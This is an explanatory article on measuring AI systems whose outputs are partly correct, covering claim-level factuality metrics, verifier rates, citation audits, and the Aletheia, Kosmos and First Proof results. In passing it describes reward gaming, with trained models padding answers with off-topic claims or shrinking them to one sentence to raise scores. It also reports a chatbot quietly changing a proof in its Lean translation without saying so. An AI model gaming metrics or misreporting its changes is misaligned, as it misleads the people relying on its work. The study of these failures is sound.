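# Judging AI Systems Whose Results Are Only Partly Correct: Measurement, Verification, Flagging and Correction

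## What does it mean for a system's output to be partly correct?

An AI system's output is partly correct when some of it is right and some of it is wrong. Single answers have always had this problem, but it became larger in practice once systems began to return work in bulk, such as hundreds of proofs, long research reports with a citation for every statement, or large sets of changes to a program. People now receive more than they can read before they have to decide whether to rely on it. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reported that OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later because of one sign error. The withdrawal did not establish how many of the other 719 are right.

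Here, a result is one complete output offered as an answer to one problem, such as a proof, a finding or a patch to a program. A claim is a statement, in a result or a report, that someone can judge true or false on its own. A batch is all the results that a system returns from one set of problems.

### Wrong results, wrong claims, wrong steps

The damage an error does depends on where it occurs. In a batch of answers, a flaw in one normally doesn't affect the others. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, a Google DeepMind research agent, on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Mathematicians were able to grade 200 of the answers, and judged 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. The 63 keep whatever value they have, provided someone can pick them out of the 200.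 An error can spread, however, when results build on one another. Two of the manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew failed because they used a construction that the sign error had made invalid.

A report contains many claims, and the wrong ones are harder to set aside because the text mixes them with the correct ones. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that takes a dataset and a research objective, works for up to twelve hours and writes scientific reports. Scientists judged 102 statements from three of its reports and found 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements from data analysis and 82.1% for statements from the literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined the two into an interpretation. The reports were therefore least reliable for readers who mainly want the interpretation.

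The calculation is different for an argument, because its steps depend on one another. If a report contains twenty separate claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, then on average nineteen are right and usable. If a proof has twenty steps, each with the same 95% chance, and every step is needed, then the chance that the whole proof is right is 0.95^20, or about 36%, assuming the errors are independent.

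Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example of a proof that fails in this way. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The faulty proof relies on factoring the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and on both factors being nonnegative. The factoring is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the product equals −1, so the whole argument fails. The theorem is still true, because the correct factoring is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which cannot be negative when x ≥ −1. Someone who looks only at the conclusion will therefore miss the failure.

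Some errors matter less than others, which a simple error count doesn't reflect. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues print a proof by another of their models, for a strengthened version of Problem 75 in the database. The model's original text contained two errors. One was an invalid step, which the team could repair only by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom that standard set theory can neither prove nor refute. The repaired theorem is therefore weaker than the one the model had claimed. The other error was an invented reference in a side remark that played no role in the proof.

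### Five things that "correct" can mean

People call AI output "right" in at least five senses: it is true, it is supported by the cited source, it answers the intended question, it is new, or it is worth having. Output is right in some of these senses but not others more often than one might expect.

An answer can be true even when the source it cites does not support it. On a question about colouring the edges of a graph, Aletheia gave the correct answer and credited the right mathematician, but invented publication details for a still-unpublished manuscript. Ordinary papers also contain false references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and found that about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that does not exist, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

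Measuring whether statements are true therefore does not measure whether their citations support them. The scientists who judged the Kosmos statements did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement "Supported" when their own analysis or literature search confirmed it. Despite the label, the 79.4% figure measures how often the statements were true, not how often a reader who follows a citation will find the evidence.

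A correct result can also answer a different question from the one intended. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend, and that reading often made the problem trivial. In most cases, a technical term had two accepted meanings and the agent chose the wrong one. In others, the problem was misworded. For example, the database had accurately copied Problem 75 from a 1995 paper in which Erdős himself had misstated it, so Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial problem that was not the one he meant. Similarly, a software patch can pass every test without fixing the problem the user reported.

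A correct result may not be new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. The solutions were correct, but they had already been published. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the database of Erdős problems, explained that "open" on his site means only that he does not know of a solution. A result can also repeat earlier work without copying it. Kosmos was given measurements of brain chemistry in cooled mice and reached the same main finding as the team that had collected the data, which had not yet published its study. The agreement is decent evidence that the finding is true, but it added nothing to what the team knew.

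The value of a result depends on who wants it and for what. Five of Aletheia's answers appeared to be new, though three covered only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the five amounts to a research paper by itself and that some are at the level of exercises for graduate students. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant. Bad writing can also get a result rejected, whether or not the proof is sound. A mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. GPT-5's ten finds were useful even though they were not new, because Bloom had missed those papers.

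Some of these senses also take more work to check than others. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and most arduous work came after they had checked the mathematics, when they had to establish whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it addressed the problem as intended. A program that checks proofs cannot help with either task. During this work, their count of new solutions fell from nine to five.

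### Precision, yield and coverage

Suppose a system attempts 200 problems and returns 100 results, of which 70 are right. Here, a result is right if it is true and answers the intended question, whether or not it is new or worthwhile.

Precision is the share of returned results that are correct, here 70 of 100, or 70%. For a report, it is the share of claims that are correct. Coverage is the share of problems the system answers instead of abstaining, here 100 of 200, or 50%. Yield is the number of correct results divided by the number of problems attempted, here 70 of 200, or 35%. When each problem gets at most one result, yield is coverage times precision, 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

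A system can easily inflate its precision by returning only its safest results. Yield is harder to inflate, but calculating it requires knowing how many problems the system tried, which a list of successes doesn't show. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, asks laboratories that release many results at once to state how many problems of comparable difficulty their models attempted and failed to solve. For Aletheia, the number of problems tried is public. It gave answers that met the intended question on 13 of 700 problems, a yield of just under 2%.

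Some results are neither clearly correct nor clearly incorrect. Graders set aside 12 of Aletheia's 212 candidate answers as ambiguous, for instance because the question was open-ended. Precision depends slightly on whether one counts these answers as wrong or excludes them, so whoever reports it should state which.

### Verifiers, verification status and flags

A verifier is any procedure, human or automatic, that accepts or rejects a claim or result. Examples include a journal referee, a test suite, a second language model and a proof-checking program. Two rates describe how good a verifier is. The true-accept rate is the share of correct results it accepts, and the false-accept rate is the share of wrong results it accepts. Judging a verifier takes both rates, because one that accepts everything has a perfect true-accept rate.

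A verifier's false-accept rate is the share of all wrong answers that it accepts, which is easy to confuse with the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Aletheia's own verifier narrowed the 700 problems to the 212 candidates, and 68.5% of the gradable candidates were wrong. Calculating the verifier's false-accept rate would also require counting the wrong answers it rejected, but the team had no time to grade the rejected answers.

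Human verifiers also make mistakes, both by accepting wrong results and by rejecting correct ones. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) records a criticism that its reviewers had to withdraw. An early check had found an apparent error in a lemma, along with a plausible counterexample. But the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed the probability of a failure into the probability of a success. The reviewers had therefore refuted a formula that was not in the manuscript. Mistakes of this kind lower the true-accept rate.

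The word "verified" alone carries little information because verifiers check such different things. A verification status is a statement of who or what has checked a result, and exactly what was checked. For example, Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot the faulty proof about the cubic polynomial and asked for the same argument in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step of a proof. The chatbot returned a Lean proof that passed the check because it used the correct factoring, a change the chatbot did not point out. An accurate status would be "theorem checked in Lean, written proof not checked". If the status were only "verified in Lean", a reader would probably think the written proof was sound.

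A status can also be conditional. *KAPPA* (2026), which reports on using Lean and language-model agents to check the proofs in statistics papers, lists one theorem as verified provided that one direction of an earlier lemma holds. AGMAI suggests similar wording for a proof whose formal version assumes standard, accepted results.

A flag is cruder. It is a visible mark that a claim is doubtful or unchecked, such as the word "unverified" beside a theorem.

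### Why one score cannot describe the batch

Of the hundred results, a verifier has accepted 40, and all 40 are right. Nobody has checked the other 60. Since 70 of the hundred are right, 30 of those 60 must be right too.

| Part of the batch | Results | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Unverified | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Whole batch | 100 | 70 | 70% |

An unverified result has only a 50% chance of being correct. The 70% figure is accurate for the whole batch but misleads a reader who opens an unverified result. That reader is also the one most likely to use the figure, since nobody needs odds for the 40 results that have passed verification. The same problem will arise wherever the verifier reaches the sound results first, or a publisher checks its most promising results and averages them in with the rest.

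More scores of the same kind do not solve this problem. A second system could attempt the same 200 problems and also return 100 results with 70 right, but with none verified and nothing to indicate which are more likely to be right. It would have the same precision, yield and coverage as the first. Someone who needs results to build on today would get 40 from the first system and none from the second. Someone prepared to check unverified results one at a time would prefer the second, because seven in ten of its unverified results are right, compared with five in ten of the first system's.

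If the publisher of the first batch withholds every unverified result, precision rises from 70% to 100%, but yield drops from 35% to 20%, because 30 right results are withheld along with 30 wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong result harms the reader and how much work it takes to check one. None of the scores measures either of these.

The figure of 70 depends on how "right" is defined. Aletheia's precision on 200 graded answers is 31.5% if "correct" means true, 6.5% if the answer must also address the question Erdős intended, and 2.5% if it must also be new, counting partial solutions. Precision would be zero if each answer had to merit its own research paper.

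## How is the accuracy of single claims in a long report measured?

Calculating a report's precision first requires deciding what counts as one claim and how to check whether it is correct. The usual procedure has five steps, illustrated here with an invented sentence: "Maria Lund, one of the finest chemists of her generation, grew up in Oslo, finished her doctorate in 1975 and joined the University of Bergen in 1978."

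1. Split the text into atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and make sense alone. This sentence contains four.
2. Discard what nobody can check. That Lund was among the finest chemists of her generation is an opinion, which leaves three claims.
3. Look for evidence on each claim, either in a reference work chosen beforehand or through a web search.
4. Judge each claim against the evidence, which may support it, contradict it or do neither. Suppose the sources confirm Oslo and Bergen but date the doctorate to 1977.
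5. Combine the judgements into a score. Two of the three claims hold up, so precision is 67%.

People can do all of this by hand, but language models now usually do most of it. They split text into claims quite faithfully. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a check in which two researchers compared 410 claims that a model had extracted with the original answers. One claim misstated the original, 13 made no sense without their context, and the model had missed three claims.

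### FActScore, SAFE and F1@K

The best-known early version of the method comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. If A is the set of atomic claims in a response, and C is a source that the evaluator trusts, then

score of a response = (number of claims in A that C supports) / (number of claims in A)

A system's FActScore is the average of this over all the prompts it answers. Prompts it declines don't count.

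The team asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Those systems are now long out of date. The study also found that sentences are too large a unit to score, because ChatGPT's contained 4.4 facts on average and about 40% of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. Human labelling cost about $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, whose scores came within two percentage points of the human ones.

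FActScore doesn't measure how much a response leaves out, as Min and colleagues pointed out, so a system can raise its score by writing less. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, when they retrained one small model with each of five published methods for making models more factual. After training with one of these methods, FAITH, the model answered requests for a biography with a single short sentence. This version had the highest precision, 37.4%, but gave only 0.4 supported claims per biography, compared with 12 from the model before retraining.

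SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses this problem. A language model splits the response, writes web searches for each claim and judges the claim from what the searches return. The accompanying score, F1@K, penalises responses that say too little. For a response with T claims, of which S are supported:

precision P = S / T

recall R = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

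F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. It is low whenever either precision or recall is low. With K set at 20, a response with five claims, all supported, has perfect precision but only 25% recall, so it scores 40%. A response with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, scores 89%.

The score depends heavily on K. A response with 90 supported claims out of 100 scores 94.7% when K is 64 and 64.7% when K is 178. *HalluLens* (2025) reports a similar gap for GPT-4 Turbo, which scores 95.0 at the smaller K and 66.4 at the larger. Evaluators often set K to the median number of claims that the models under comparison produce. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) object that this median reflects how much those models write, while the number of facts a good answer needs depends on the question.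 Amatya and colleagues found that changing the set of models, and therefore K, could shift F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical responses.

Jafari and colleagues propose dropping K. Their method retrieves documents about the question, extracts the facts in them, and defines recall as the share of those facts that the response covers. A language model also rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and for how central it is to the topic. These ratings are used as weights, and weighted recall is the covered facts' share of the total weight. On biographies, six models had unweighted recall of only 3% to 11%. Recall measured this way depends on which documents the search retrieves, but those documents are at least related to the question.

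No single measure has replaced the older ones. Jafari and colleagues and Amatya and colleagues both split text into claims with VeriScore, another method from 2024, which extracts only checkable claims and takes the surrounding sentences into account. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes two faster related methods. VeriFastScore extracts and checks all the claims in roughly one pass of a model, and FaStFact skips the search for some claims when the model's confidence in them is already high. F1@K is still in use, though Amatya and colleagues report it both with and without irrelevant claims.

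### Padding, splitting and dependence

Suppose a biography of a chemist named Lund makes four substantial claims and two are right, so its precision is 50%. The writer adds six true statements that are trivial or repeat each other, such as that Lund was a chemist and that she worked in chemistry. Precision rises to 80%, although the reader has learned nothing new. F1@K rises even more, from 33% to 89% when K is 8, because the padding also counts towards recall. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) adopts F1@K partly because a model can inflate plain accuracy by repeating one correct fact, but the formula prevents this only if someone removes the repeats before counting.

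Core, a method that Zhengping Jiang and colleagues published in 2025, adds a filter for this purpose. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) describes Core as selecting unique and informative claims. If it worked perfectly, it would bring the padded biography's score back to 50%.

Padding also occurs in practice. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies for each training method that produced long answers. One of the methods, FactGRPO, rewards supported claims almost regardless of relevance, so a model can increase its reward by adding off-topic claims. When the team filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general requests. The true drop is probably smaller, because the filter was too strict. On claims where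 two human annotators agreed, the filter was correct for 99% of those it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

The score also depends on how a sentence is split into claims. PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, whereas Wikipedia gives November 2020. The sentence scores 0% if it is treated as one claim, 50% if the splitter divides it into one claim about citizenship and one about the date, and 100% if the splitter omits the date.

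Splitting a report into smaller claims shows more precisely where an error lies, but it can remove the dates and conditions that make a statement true or false. For example, "the drug extends life in mice" must not become "the drug extends life". *TriQua* (2026) tries to split claims finely while keeping these qualifiers, and compares itself with VeriScore, which keeps them inside the claim, and with RefChecker, which reduces each fact to a triple. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) sets five requirements for a good split: the claims should be checkable, coherent and clear, and together they should cover the original without repetition.

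Even when Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice with the same splitter, fewer than half produced the same list of claims both times. A difference of a point or two between systems may therefore be meaningless, and scores from different splitters are hardly comparable.

Claims can also depend on one another. If Lund never worked at Bergen, then she didn't lead its chemistry department or retire from it either, so one mistake produces three wrong claims. Some evaluators would count all three, and others would count only one. In the study by Min and colleagues, annotators labelled a claim "irrelevant" if it rested on an earlier unsupported claim or had nothing to do with the prompt. The first reason was much more common for ChatGPT. Claims labelled irrelevant still counted against the score. Based on the published shares, leaving them out would have raised ChatGPT's score from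 58% to about 65%.

### Central claims and minor ones

All of the scores above, except weighted recall, treat every claim as equally important. But if someone asks how many planets the solar system has, a long answer that says nine is a bad answer, even if everything it says about Jupiter is correct.

Wanner and colleagues tested how much a mistake like this affects the scores. They collected model-written answers to 6,733 questions and had a model delete or falsify the most important piece of information in each answer, changing as little else as possible. For a question about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the falsified answer replaced "Apache" with "Sioux" at the point where it answered the question. On questions with a single right answer, falsification lowered the average FActScore only from 82.6% to 76.6%. The answers contained about 22 claims on average, so one false claim lowers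 the score by four to five points, which accounts for most of the drop. When the model deleted the key information instead, the score did not fall, because FActScore checks only the claims an answer contains.

An alternative metric, VITAL, has a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and measures precision only on the vital claims. This precision fell from 72.8% to 48.7% when the answers were falsified. A stricter version marks an answer as faulty if any vital claim is unsupported. It marked 89.5% of the falsified answers, but also 45% of the originals. Some of those originals probably did contain errors, so 45% is not simply the false-alarm rate. VITAL works less well on open-ended requests, such as those about a person's life, because it is hard to say which facts are vital. On open-ended requests, the stricter version marked 73.8% of the falsified answers and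 52.7% of the originals.

A gentler approach gives each claim a weight. *MAD-Fact* (2025) defines weighted precision as the total weight of the correct claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If the number of planets has weight 10 and nine minor claims have weight 1 each, an answer that gets only the number wrong scores 9/19, or 47%, instead of the 90% it would score without weights. The difficulty is choosing the weights. If the number of planets had weight 5, the same answer would score 64%, and Wanner and colleagues leave open where the values should come from.

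### Supported by a source, or true?

Because these methods check for support rather than truth, a true claim gets the same verdict as a false one if the search finds no evidence. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biographies against web search results and then against the subject's Wikipedia article. With Wikipedia, precision dropped by about twenty points for the training methods that produced long answers, and their ranking changed. Changing the source of evidence affected the scores more than changing the training method did.

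To check VeriScore, two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing its verdicts. Where the two agreed, they found that 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted were supported, but so were 35% of those it had rejected. VeriScore therefore tends to underestimate precision.

Sources can also mislead a checker who trusts them. Min and colleagues describe a claim that a film won its director several debut awards. Wikipedia's text matched the claim, but a table on the site listed only one award, and the news article that the text cited did not support the claim.

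Searching also cannot verify some claims in research reports. When a system analyses a new dataset and reports a correlation, no published source can confirm it, so someone has to repeat the analysis.

### The Kosmos evaluation

In the Kosmos study of November 2025, scientists repeated the analyses. Mitchener and colleagues drew the 102 statements from three reports that they considered representative. The scientists worked from the report and the dataset, and could answer "supported", "refuted" or "unsure". If a scientist was unsure because a statement was unclear, Mitchener and colleagues clarified it or added information and asked again.

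The published percentages are consistent with the counts below. The intervals are 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to express the uncertainty of a proportion, calculated on the assumption that the statements are independent.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64% to 92% |
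| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36% to 77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71% to 86% |

"Accurate" meant something different for each type of statement. For data analysis, evaluators tried to reproduce the finding with their own code, but the numbers did not have to match exactly. For literature, they marked a statement as refuted if any part of it was obviously wrong, but could accept one that was partly supported and partly inconclusive. For interpretations, they received a summary of the findings behind the statement, assumed the summary was correct, and judged whether the statement followed reasonably from it, without doing any analysis themselves.

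The lowest score may therefore be too high, because an interpretation could pass even if the finding it was based on was false. This is another case of the problem of dependent claims. If some findings were wrong, as the first row suggests, the share of interpretations that are both reasonable and based on true findings is probably below 57.9%.

The refuted statements show some of what goes wrong. In one analysis, Kosmos apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice, which made a weak correlation look very strong. In one interpretation, it treated a rise from 30% to 31% in the share of one type of fat molecule as an adaptation to cold. The evaluator doubted that such a small change meant anything. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos tends to confuse statistical significance with scientific value.

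The mix-up with the mice also shows why the interval for the total is too narrow. Any other statement that used the same muddled values would be wrong too, so statements from one report are not independent evidence. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of statements per report and ρ is how strongly statements in the same report resemble each other. With 34 statements per report and a ρ of just 0.05, the 102 statements count as about 38 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 64% to 89%. Three reports are too few to estimate ρ reliably, and no interval covers the possibility that the chosen reports were better or worse than usual.

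According to the study, each discovery in a Kosmos report comes with about 25 claims. If 79.4% of claims are accurate, an average of about five per discovery would be wrong.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) independently tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced in radiation biology. For each hypothesis, they compared the genes Kosmos had picked with thousands of random choices from the same data.

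- Kosmos proposed that the activity of certain DNA-repair genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation through the protein p53. About 76% of random gene sets showed a correlation at least as strong, and the correlation ran in the wrong direction.
- It named two genes, CDO1 and OGT, as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. Only 0.39% of random genes matched CDO1, but 34% matched OGT.
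- It proposed a set of 12 genes to predict the return of prostate cancer. The set ranked patients by risk better than about 98% of random sets, but 37% of random sets had an effect at least as large.

Nusrat and Nusrat count one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false one. Splitting the second hypothesis by gene would give four claims, only one of them well supported. The verdict "false" on the first hypothesis is also rather strong, because the test used only four cell lines. With so few, even a perfect rank correlation has a two-sided p-value of 0.083 in the ordinary test, so the data could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis either. The evaluation shows that Kosmos can present a very weak finding as a discovery, but three hypotheses are too few to confirm or correct the figure of 79.4%.

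### Six months of work, or four

The Kosmos study also estimates how much work a run replaces, and arrives at two figures that measure different things.

The larger figure, 6.14 months, is the average estimate from seven academic groups that collaborated on the study. Each read the report from a full-length run, listed the findings it considered valuable, and estimated how long its own laboratory would have taken to produce similar findings without AI tools. To help it judge, each group was first asked how long a comparable earlier finding had taken. The groups were estimating work they had not done, and they were not a random sample of laboratories, as they had supplied the research questions and data. Their estimates varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 2.49 months. Even for a random sample, that much variation would give a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 8.4 months for the average.

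Mitchener and colleagues calculated the smaller figure, 4.1 months, by allowing 15 minutes for each paper that Kosmos read and two hours for each data analysis, with 174 working hours in a month. An average run included 1,500 papers (375 hours) and 166 analyses (332 hours), which comes to 707 hours, or about 4.1 months. The text says the estimate is based on six runs, but the figure caption says seven. The calculation assumes that a scientist would need to read all 1,500 papers and run all 166 analyses. An expert who knew which papers to skip would need less time, and a system that read twice as many papers without benefit would appear to save more.

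The two figures support each other less than they seem to, because they measure different things. One is calendar time in a laboratory, where several people may work on one project or one person on several, and the other is one person's hours of labour. Neither subtracts the time scientists need to find a report's errors, which the study describes as considerable.

### Whether citations support their sentences

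The Kosmos evaluators did not look at the cited code and papers. Checking whether sources support the sentences that cite them takes a separate audit, in which someone compares each sentence with its source.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) defines two measures of a report's citations. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number the report could have made, counting one for each case in which one of its sources supports one of its statements. In the paper's example, a report makes seven citations, four of them accurate, and could have made ten accurate ones. Its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

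The checker must also judge whether the citation supports the claim separately from whether the claim is true. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs a language model that judges research reports to give one verdict on whether the cited source supports the claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. The first verdict must rest on the cited source alone, even if other sources support the claim. A cited source that supports only part of the claim counts as partial support.

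That middle category matters a lot in *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a large audit of answers to unsolved biomedical questions. The audit first checked whether each cited paper or clinical trial existed. Nearly all did, except those cited by one model, GLM-5.1. A language model then judged whether the 4,649 real citations supported the claims beside them.

| Model | Real citations | Full support | Partial support | Wrong paper |
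|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

The citations were right 84% of the time if partial support counts as correct, and 37% if it doesn't. Partial support can arise when a sentence makes several claims and its source covers only some of them, so splitting the sentences first would make the result easier to interpret. The result also depends on which language model judges the citations. A second model put the share of wrong papers at 10.6% instead of 15.9%. Either way, a working link is poor evidence that the source supports the sentence.

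*SurveyGraph* (2026) reports a smaller audit by the developers of a system that writes literature surveys. They sampled 160 sentences with citations and compared their wording with the titles, abstracts and stored text of the cited papers. By this test, 80.6% of the sentences had at least a partial basis in the cited papers. Shared wording is weak evidence, since a sentence can use the right terms and still reverse the finding, and the developers treat the test only as a first screening. In an earlier check, they looked at 24 sentences individually and found 15 (62.5%) fully supported, 7 partly supported and 2 unsupported. That sample was very small, and the developers judged it themselves.

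Some kinds of statement about a paper seem particularly unreliable. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) examines claims by AI systems that an existing paper closely matches a proposed research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 such claims (68%) about papers the researchers supplied, though the interval is wide, from 38% to 100%.

An audit also applies only to the audited version of the report. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), research agents revised their own drafts. OpenAI's agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11.2 citations. After Perplexity's Sonar agent reflected on its work and rewrote it, 68% of its reports contained no citations.

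## How is success counted when a system attempts many problems?

Aletheia attempted 700 of Erdős's problems, and 13 of its answers were correct and addressed the question Erdős meant. Those 13 are 1.9% of the problems it attempted, 6.5% of the answers that mathematicians managed to grade, and 48% of the 27 answers that went on to specialists. All three percentages are accurate, but a reader who sees only one of them can't tell which total it is based on.

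### From problems attempted to new results

A batch shrinks in stages between the first problem and the last new result, and each stage has its own rate. If each problem gets at most one answer, the rates are:

- coverage = answers returned / problems attempted
- gradable share = answers graded / answers returned
- technical precision = true answers / answers graded
- on-target share = true answers to the intended question / true answers
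- novelty share = new answers / true answers to the intended question

Multiplying technical precision by the on-target share gives precision in the stricter sense, where a right answer must also address the intended question. Multiplying all five rates gives the yield of new results. The counts from Feng and colleagues give the following values.

| Stage | Answers | Rate from the stage before | Share of the 700 |
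|---|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | | 100% |
| Returned (passed Aletheia's own verifier) | 212 | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| Graded | 200 | 94.3% | 28.6% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% | 9.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 20.6% | 1.9% |
| Apparently new, in whole or part | 5 | 38.5% | 0.7% |

Which rate matters depends on what the reader wants to decide. A mathematician with one of the 212 answers needs the precision, because the problems Aletheia declined don't affect the chance that this answer is correct. Someone deciding whether to run the system on another list of problems needs the yield. The last row matters most to anyone asking what the run added to mathematics.

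### What happened to the Erdős answers

The run took a week in December 2025. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, filtered the answers first, and people then graded the remaining ones in two rounds. Most graders in the first round were not specialists in the problem's field. They worked quickly, accepting that their judgements might be noisier, and narrowed the answers to 27. Specialists on the team then examined those, and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

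Feng and colleagues describe the 50 answers that were true but solved some other problem as "technically valid but mathematically meaningless". Most came from ambiguous terms such as "convolution", which can mean two different ways of combining sequences, and nobody had given Aletheia the conventions that Bloom's website uses. When the wrong definition makes a problem trivial, a mathematician learns nothing new from a correct proof. The 50 answers did expose badly worded problems, for which the team planned to propose new wording. The figure of 13 therefore partly measures how well the problems were stated. If its instructions had included the definitions, Aletheia would have attempted the intended version of many of those problems, but nobody knows how many it would have solved.

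Checking whether the remaining answers were new took longer than checking the proofs, because a search for earlier solutions has no obvious place to stop and an earlier solution may be hard to recognize. The answer to Problem 1089 was in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have known that it settled a question of Erdős's. Problem 397 was a variant of a problem from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. A search for Erdős's name would be unlikely to find either.

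Feng and colleagues' count of new results fell from nine to five as they searched the literature and then circulated the solutions privately among outside experts. Their count of meaningful correct answers also fell, to 13 from a substantially higher number. Neither drop came from finding mistakes in the proofs. Five may still be too many, since they call their classification an upper bound on novelty and find it highly plausible that people worked out the remaining solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing.

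It would be natural to read 13 out of 700 as the rate at which Aletheia can prove things, but the 13 are not all proofs of the same kind:

| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found a published solution | 5 |
| Solved a problem that someone had already solved | 3 |
| Solved part of a problem, apparently for the first time | 3 |
| Solved a whole problem, apparently for the first time | 2 |

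Only five of the 13 are complete proofs that the system worked out itself. For the three rediscoveries, the team could check that Aletheia hadn't copied the published solution during the run, but could not rule out that it had learned the idea in training.

Finding a forgotten solution is useful, but it is different from proving a result, and counting the two together can change a score a great deal. In *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested seven AI agents on 40 problems that were open until 2026 but now have known solutions. Without access to the literature, the best agent solved 7 of the 40. With access to the live web, the best result was 27, nearly always because the agent had fetched the published solution.

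The denominator of 700 is flawed too, because it mixes very hard problems with ones that were open mainly because nobody had looked at them. It also includes 500 answers whose correctness is unknown. Aletheia's verifier rejected 488 of these, which nobody graded, and the other 12 remained ambiguous. The yield is 1.9% if all 500 were wrong and 73% if all were right. The second figure is not credible, but only grading a sample of the rejected answers could show how far the true yield is above 1.9%. If graders had picked 50 of them at random and found none correct, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the 488 were correct. That would put the yield below about 6%, leaving the ambiguous answers aside.

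### First Proof: ten problems with known answers

One way to get a clearer denominator for a success rate is to use problems with known but unpublished solutions. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, collects such problems from working mathematicians in sets of ten, so the total is fixed before any system starts.

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posted the questions for its first round in February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted while anyone who wished could attempt the questions. The rules barred mathematical help from people, but the organisers did not enforce them or formally grade the solutions. The round produced at least three different scores.

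In the organisers' own tests, the models solved two of the ten problems. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported that the models had offered confident proofs for all ten, and that a nearly identical proof already existed for one of the two they got right. A sketch of a proof for another problem was also online, but the models failed to complete it.

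OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the ten problems and at first thought six of the proofs were probably right. By the time it published *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it had dropped one and claimed at least five. Its staff had sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, had asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems had picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. A score of five out of ten under those conditions measures what the model and the people helping it achieved together, over an unstated number of attempts.

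The third score pooled everyone's attempts. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, language models had together solved at least six of the ten problems, although some submissions were nearly impossible to check.

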